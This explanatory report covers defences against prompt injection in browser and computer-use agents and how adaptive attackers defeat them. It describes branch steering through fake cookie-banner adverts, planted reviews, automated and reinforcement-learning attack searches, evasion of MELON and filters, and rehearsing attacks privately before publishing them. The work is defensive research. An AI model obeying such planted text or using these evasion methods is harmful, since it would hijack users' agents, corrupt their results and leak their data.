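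Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of actions would solve it whatever the data, and data-dependent otherwise. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is an extreme data-dependent task, because the list itself determines what the agent has to do. If the planner is given that list, it may be reading text written by a stranger.

Researchers disagree about how often this matters. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) examined WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, and found all of its tasks compatible with a program written in advance. For 81% of the tasks, the program would need no language model while it ran. For the other 19%, it would need one to interpret text, such as by summarising reviews, but not to choose actions. The analysis assumes that each site offers a complete, documented set of operations,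 which few do. WebArena's tasks also take place on a few known sites, whereas the sites a research agent will visit can rarely be predicted. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) similarly recommends full plans for highly structured sites and step-by-step planning where pages are dynamic or the next step depends on the data.

### Browser and computer-use agents in 2026

Several groups have tried to extend these guarantees to agents that click and type. A tool called "send_email" has a known effect, but a click may submit a form, delete a file or follow an advert, depending on what is under the pointer. The planner therefore needs information about the screen, which mixes the site's own buttons with text from strangers.

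Foerster and colleagues kept CaMeL's planner from seeing the screen. The planner writes a program with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page, and a quarantined model looks at the screen to determine which branch applies. The average program had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of its steps were fallbacks that never ran. An unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. With the protected design, the same model solved 31 of these on the first attempt and 62 within five. The paper's headline figure of 57% retained performance is the five-attempt result, so achieving it in practice would require a way to recognise which attempt worked.

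Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, instead gave the planner a description of everything each website can do. Their agent, Baya, writes and tests a program against this description, and separate software runs it on the live site. If the program fails, the planner receives only error messages generated by the trusted interface, never text from the site, and can try again up to three times. On 581 WebArena tasks, Baya completed 77.8%, while an ordinary agent with the same site descriptions completed 66.7%. Separation therefore did not lower the overall completion rate, perhaps because a program counts and sorts more reliably than an agent clicking through pages. However, Baya took 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the ordinary agent.

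The researchers had to build the descriptions by hand. The forum in WebArena, for example, offers software only 16 operations, which don't include voting or replying, so the researchers wrote the missing ones. Nobody will have done this for 50 unfamiliar shops. Automating the work would mean sending an agent to explore each site, where planted text could influence the description that the planner later trusts.

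Nikolić and colleagues' method, Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), lets the planner see the page but replaces each untrusted part, such as a review, comment or advert, with a labelled box. The planner can ask a quarantined model about a box, but the answer must be yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list, so it can't contain a sentence from the page. UCM largely preserved task completion on ten purpose-built sites, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On a copy of GitLab, the agents declared four of 41 kinds of task unsolvable because the answer was free text, such as a contributor's name. UCM can pass such text to the planner if the user approves it, but this brings back the weaknesses of approval steps.

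*Prismata* (Villa, Tan et al., 2026) restricts what the agent can click as well as what it can read. A model decides whether the user's task requires each button or link, based only on that element and the parts of the page that enclose it. For example, an agent ordering a bow tie can't reset the user's password, because the software has disabled the password-reset button. Prismata needs no help from site owners, but it isn't designed to stop fake reviews from influencing a purchase.

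SA-CUA, a system by Seip and colleagues, starts with the whole screen covered and uncovers only what fixed rules mark as the site's own. It also guards against some false values. Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. Before seeing that name, a trusted component works out what it should be from the user's request, the planner's knowledge or a trusted registry. Ordinary code then compares the two names, and the agent can use the one from the post only if they match.

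The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed and the share of attacks that succeeded, without and with each design. The tests differ, so only the first two rows are directly comparable.

| Design | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attacks successful, unprotected | Attacks successful, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL for computer use | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.5% | 0% |
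| SA-CUA | 58.3% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 0% |
| Baya | 66.7% | 77.8% | 16.2% | 0% |
| UCM, on simple GitLab tasks | 100% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Prismata | 29.9% | 26.6% | 85.5% | 0.7% |

The first two rows come from Seip and colleagues, who ran both designs with GPT-5.6 Luna on 36 OSWorld tasks and 65 attack cases. SA-CUA also completed only 49.5% of the ordinary website tasks that Nikolić and colleagues had written, compared with 91.9% for an unprotected agent. Many of those tasks require the agent to act on text that no trusted source can confirm. SA-CUA doesn't let the planner use even a yes-or-no answer from such text, but UCM does.

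Seip and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to find and buy a laptop that meets some condition. Often the agent can check the condition only against the seller's own description. It can refuse, ask the user, or trust the seller, and no arrangement of models removes that choice. SA-CUA used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times with caching.

A well-trained model may be a better choice than privilege separation for some tasks. Seip and colleagues tested Claude models with Anthropic's default safeguards against ten attacks they considered hard. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed all ten of the user's tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, both times sending a sales report to an impostor whose address resembled a colleague's. Zero failures in ten is consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, so this small test can't replace a guarantee.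 But it suggests that a user who switches from Opus 5 to SA-CUA would give up many tasks to remove a risk that may already be small.

### How a guarantee can fail

UCM's guarantee holds only if the software covers every piece of untrusted text. Site owners could label this text themselves, and Nikolić and colleagues needed just 15 to 30 rules per site to label it by hand. Without such labels, a language model has to infer which text is untrusted from the page's structure. In Nikolić and colleagues' tests, the model missed none of the groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. Seip and colleagues, using other models and a broader definition of untrusted text, found UCM's method left 37% to 44% of untrusted free text exposed.

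A single gap still leaves some of the protection in place. When Nikolić and colleagues deliberately exposed the attack text, 6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 17% for the undefended agent. SA-CUA left no untrusted free text exposed in 160 screen captures, but it also covered more than half of the trusted content, which helps explain why it completed fewer tasks.

Even with perfect labels, an attacker may be able to choose which of the actions allowed by the plan the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Nearly every browsing plan includes a step that closes cookie banners. The researchers made an advert that looked like a cookie banner, and the quarantined model reported the advert's position as the place to click. The program clicked on the advert, which led to the attacker's site. No instruction reached the planner, and the agent did nothing outside its plan.

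Checking the screenshot against the page's code caught the fake banner in simple adverts but not in a more elaborate format. Asking an independent model to confirm each click didn't reliably separate fake banners from real ones. An attack that altered the advert's pixels got past both checks.

UCM has a similar weakness. Suppose a user wants to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The planner can't read the project names, so it queries the quarantined model about each covered name in turn and acts on the first yes. An attacker who gets a false yes from that model can get the colleague invited to the wrong project. The attacker must guess the user's task and control one of the names, which is much harder than planting a general instruction.

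### Coarser limits

Some simpler measures separate privileges without rebuilding the agent.

Google's design for Chrome limits the agent to websites relevant to the task, some of which it may read but not click or type on. Nikolić and colleagues add that the model shouldn't receive frames from unrelated sites, and that a separate model, isolated from web content, vets each action. The design could stop a hostile advert from sending the agent to the user's bank, but it can't stop a planted review on a hotel site that the task requires. In the University of Washington's test in early 2026, Gemini in Chrome still read a frame from another site, though the test doesn't show whether Chrome had judged that site relevant.

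Logged-out browsing keeps a hijacked agent out of the user's accounts, but the agent can still corrupt its answer or leak whatever the user typed into the request. Users can usually have the agent compare hotels this way, but it may need a login to book one.

Under Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers harmful actions that don't leak data. A browsing agent can hardly avoid untrusted input or external communication, so in practice the rule requires it to browse logged out unless a human supervises it.

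Using a separate reader for each page limits how far one page's influence can spread. If a single model reads 50 shop pages in one context, text on page 12 can affect the prices it reports for the other 49. If a fresh copy of the model reads each page, that text can affect only the price reported for page 12.

Discarding the context between subtasks works similarly for an agent that both reads and acts. A hijack on page 12 is just as likely, but the reset ends it before page 13. The reset's effectiveness depends heavily on what the agent carries forward. Unlike a price, a written summary can hold an instruction, as the experiments with forged approvals in coding agents showed. A new session that begins by reading such a summary has still read untrusted text.

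These measures have much less evidence behind them than the full designs do. Nikolić and colleagues used fresh readers in UCM, but their 0% attack success rate is for the whole system and doesn't show how much the fresh readers contributed. No published work appears to compare attack success rates with and without Chrome's site limits, logged-out browsing, Meta's rule or context resets. The case for these measures rests on what they remove. It takes no experiment to show that an agent without access to the user's mail can't forward it, but the number of corrupted answers or hijacked sessions each measure would prevent is unknown.

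## Do the defences hold when attackers adapt?

Many of the low attack success rates published for trained models and filters come from tests with static attacks, but an attacker can write the injected text after the defence is in use and keep whatever gets past it.

Let *S*(*a*, *D*) be the success rate of attack *a* against defence *D*. A static test measures *S*(*a*₀, *D*) for an attack *a*₀ chosen in advance. An adaptive attacker looks for the attack with the highest success rate, and

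max *S*(*a*, *D*) ≥ *S*(*a*₀, *D*)

where the maximum covers every text the attacker could plant. A static result therefore sets only a minimum for the risk.

The true success rate of attacks can be far higher than the measured one, because designers build defences with published attacks in mind. Suppose the makers of a filter collect 1,000 hotel reviews that tell the agent to disregard its user, and adjust the filter until it catches every one. An attacker can then write a review that presents making a booking as a routine step in checking availability. The filter's perfect score on the collected reviews does not show whether it would catch the new one.

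### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences with methods adapted to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Ten of the defences target prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks. Some only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special markers, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimised against known attacks. StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers train the model itself. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters.

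Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs the agent a second time and replaces the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from planted text.

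The researchers used four attack methods, but tested each defence only with those most likely to beat it. In every method, the attacker repeatedly proposed texts, saw how the defended system responded, scored the results and revised the most promising texts. In the search method, a language model rewrote the texts, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. Against filters, it also received the filter's confidence score. In the second method, the researchers trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning and gave it the part of each defence's own paper that explained how the defence worked. They used the third, a gradient method, only on the defence RPO. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

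The table shows how the search performed on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The static attack is the benchmark's standard one. The adaptive figures are the share of scenarios in which the search succeeded within 800 attempts.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
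| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI (some scenarios left out) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any defence, even a useless one, would have got a perfect score in a static test on that model.

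Part of the increase comes from allowing up to 800 attempts instead of a single fixed text. But in the scenarios where the search succeeded against Gemini, the median number of attempts before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy among the attacks it found that was completely new to the literature or the internet.

A few defences reduced the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting and PIGuard cut it from 75% to just under 50%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would raise the rate there, but they didn't test this. PIGuard, the best of the filters, also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

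Defences based on training did no better. Meta-SecAlign's designers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, and the search raised that to 96%. The reinforcement learning attack beat StruQ in every case tested, compared with 58% for the strongest attack its designers had used. Attacks on the jailbreak defences succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. Against Data Sentinel, the attack made the model do a different task with more than 80% accuracy and evaded detection every time.

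Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON. When the researchers gave the search a description of how MELON worked, it found texts that took effect only in the first of the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, to test whether each defence could be beaten at all. Their results don't measure how many real attackers would make the effort. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, the kind that searches of the open web have mostly found.

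### People against automated search

Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the competition and the search. At least one participant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario and the search had only one run. A developer who tests a defence with one automated attacker may therefore miss attacks that a crowd would find. But of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios in 2025, the best succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

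### A better attacker on the same 40 scenarios

Automated attackers have improved since then. For Anthropic's September 2026 system card, Gray Swan ran its coding attacker and a stronger version that it had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Both made 200 attempts in each of the same 40 scenarios. The rates below are per attempt, with extended thinking on.

| Model | First attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | First attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
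|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.39% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 2.05% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.42% | 34.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 0.09% | 15.76% |

The attack success rate on Opus 5 rose 34-fold without any change to the model. Opus 5 had looked more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1, but the stronger attacker succeeded far more often against Opus 5 than against Fable 5.1.

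Probes still stopped about four-fifths of the stronger attacker's otherwise successful attacks on Opus 5, and nearly as large a share on Fable 5.1. On Sonnet 5 they stopped only about a fifth, compared with 70% of the first attacker's. Even with probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios on Opus 5, 36 on Fable 5.1 and 35 on Sonnet 5.

All of Fable 5.1's failures came from Opus 4.8, which answered about 64% of the requests in its place, so the attacker must have beaten Opus 4.8 nearly nine times in ten. None of the attacks succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the classifier selected those requests, and the attacks in them may have been easier to resist. Some attacks beat Opus 5 and Fable 5 directly.

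These rates are for coding agents and can't be converted into rates for browsing agents. They also don't reflect the effect of the action classifier that Claude Code now uses by default, so a user with every safeguard on should be better protected than the last column suggests. Anthropic has since released successors to both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

### Is the test unfair to the defence?

Anthropic calls the stronger test's conditions highly permissive because the attacker trained on the same scenarios used for scoring and had 200 attempts at each. It argues that real attackers typically have neither advantage, but it still considers the result a useful stress test and plans to make the stronger attacker its main coding benchmark.

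This objection is convincing for an attack on one company's private coding agent, but weaker for attacks through web pages, because many browsing agents are available to anyone. An attacker can install the same browser, open an account and test attacks on a private page until one works, without any victim seeing the failures. The attacker can then publish the working version, so that every agent that opens the page faces a tested attack on its first visit.

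An average over attempts can hide this danger. Suppose an attacker writes 200 versions of the Lisbon hotel review. Of these, 195 never work, and the other five work 40% of the time. The success rate over all versions is 1%. But if the attacker tries each version once, about two will succeed, and a few more trials will show that those two work often. If the attacker publishes one of them, each agent that reads it has a 40% chance of obeying.

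An attacker who rehearses still doesn't know exactly what visitors will ask or what their agents have already read. But people who send an agent to a hotel's page mostly want similar things, and the LoginTrap attacks worked most of the time on older models even though their designers didn't know the users' tasks. Rehearsals on a commercial product run on the vendor's servers, where the vendor may notice them, whereas an attacker can rehearse on an open model without anyone watching. An update to the commercial model or its probes can also spoil an attack before many agents reach the page.

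The 90.93% is therefore not a forecast for the web. But Gray Swan's attacker trained against earlier Claude models and then ran unchanged against the newer ones, whereas someone preparing a hostile page can practise on the current product.

### When the published rate changes

The reported success rate can change even when the attacker and scenarios stay the same. In July, Anthropic reported that the first coding attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 without probes, and in 13 of the 40 scenarios. In September, the reported figures were 2.68% and 27 scenarios.

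Between the reports, Anthropic began counting the answers of replacement models, and Gray Swan corrected an error in its settings. Runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because newer Claude models think unless the tester turns it off.

The replacements can explain Opus 5's rise from 0.56% to 2.68%. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5, and at its July rate of 7.03%, it alone would have added about four percentage points, more than the whole increase. No requests to Sonnet 5 were handed to another model, and its rate barely changed, from 0.31% in July to 0.3% in September. The correction can't directly explain Opus 5's rise, because both of its figures come from runs with thinking on.

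The settings error probably mattered more in the computer-use test. In July, attacks on Opus 5 appeared to succeed about as often with thinking on (0.54%) as with it off (0.39%). Anthropic's September card corrected these rates to 0.18% with thinking and 3.57% without. Anyone who relied on the July figures and turned thinking off to save money would have made the agent much easier to hijack. The corrected figures also suggest that reasoning before acting can protect some models more than tests of earlier Claude models had indicated.

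### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. No test could confirm this, but it should be taken seriously because language models still have no separate channel for data, and Nasr and colleagues beat every defence they attacked.

The failure of earlier defences doesn't show that later ones must also fail. The researchers who broke the earlier defences point out that adversarial training made image recognition models meaningfully robust only when it generated new attacks during training. Some defences for language models, such as SecPO, now do something similar. But SecPO's designers reported its low failure rates themselves, as did the designers of StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.

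The most optimistic view is the July 2026 headline in The Decoder that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection for browsers. It was based on a test with auto mode on, which found no failures in 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios.

The bigger uncertainty is how hard the attackers tried to beat Opus 5 and its safeguards. Anthropic called the July browser test adaptive, but no longer does in its September card. The attackers adapted to Opus 4.7, so the test is static for newer models. Anthropic had previously reported results from a live bug bounty, in which people attacked its latest model directly, but in July it was still setting one up for Opus 5. The prompt injection results in the September card don't include a bug bounty.

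A 0% attack success rate has misled people before. In February, VentureBeat reported that rate for Opus 4.6 in a coding test. Seven months later, the stronger coding attacker succeeded in nine out of ten attempts against Opus 5. The models and attackers differ, so the two results don't measure a decline in security, but the February result clearly didn't show that coding agents were safe.

When Anthropic published its browser results in November 2025, it wrote that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection". In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier had made the broader claim that no agentic AI system was secure against these attacks, in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted. Schneier (2026) acknowledged progress in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* but did not call the problem solved.

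Others argue that only limits built into the software around the model can give a guarantee. Nasr and colleagues' reason for not attacking CaMeL and similar designs lends this view some support. Those agents settle their plan before they read the attacker's text, so the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. But the researchers add that these designs suit only a limited set of tasks, and they recommend testing them on tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads.

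For tasks that don't suit such designs, users have to rely on the model and its safeguards. The most useful figure for them would be the success rate of skilled attackers who had weeks to work on the current browser with every safeguard on. No developer appears to have published this figure for its latest model.
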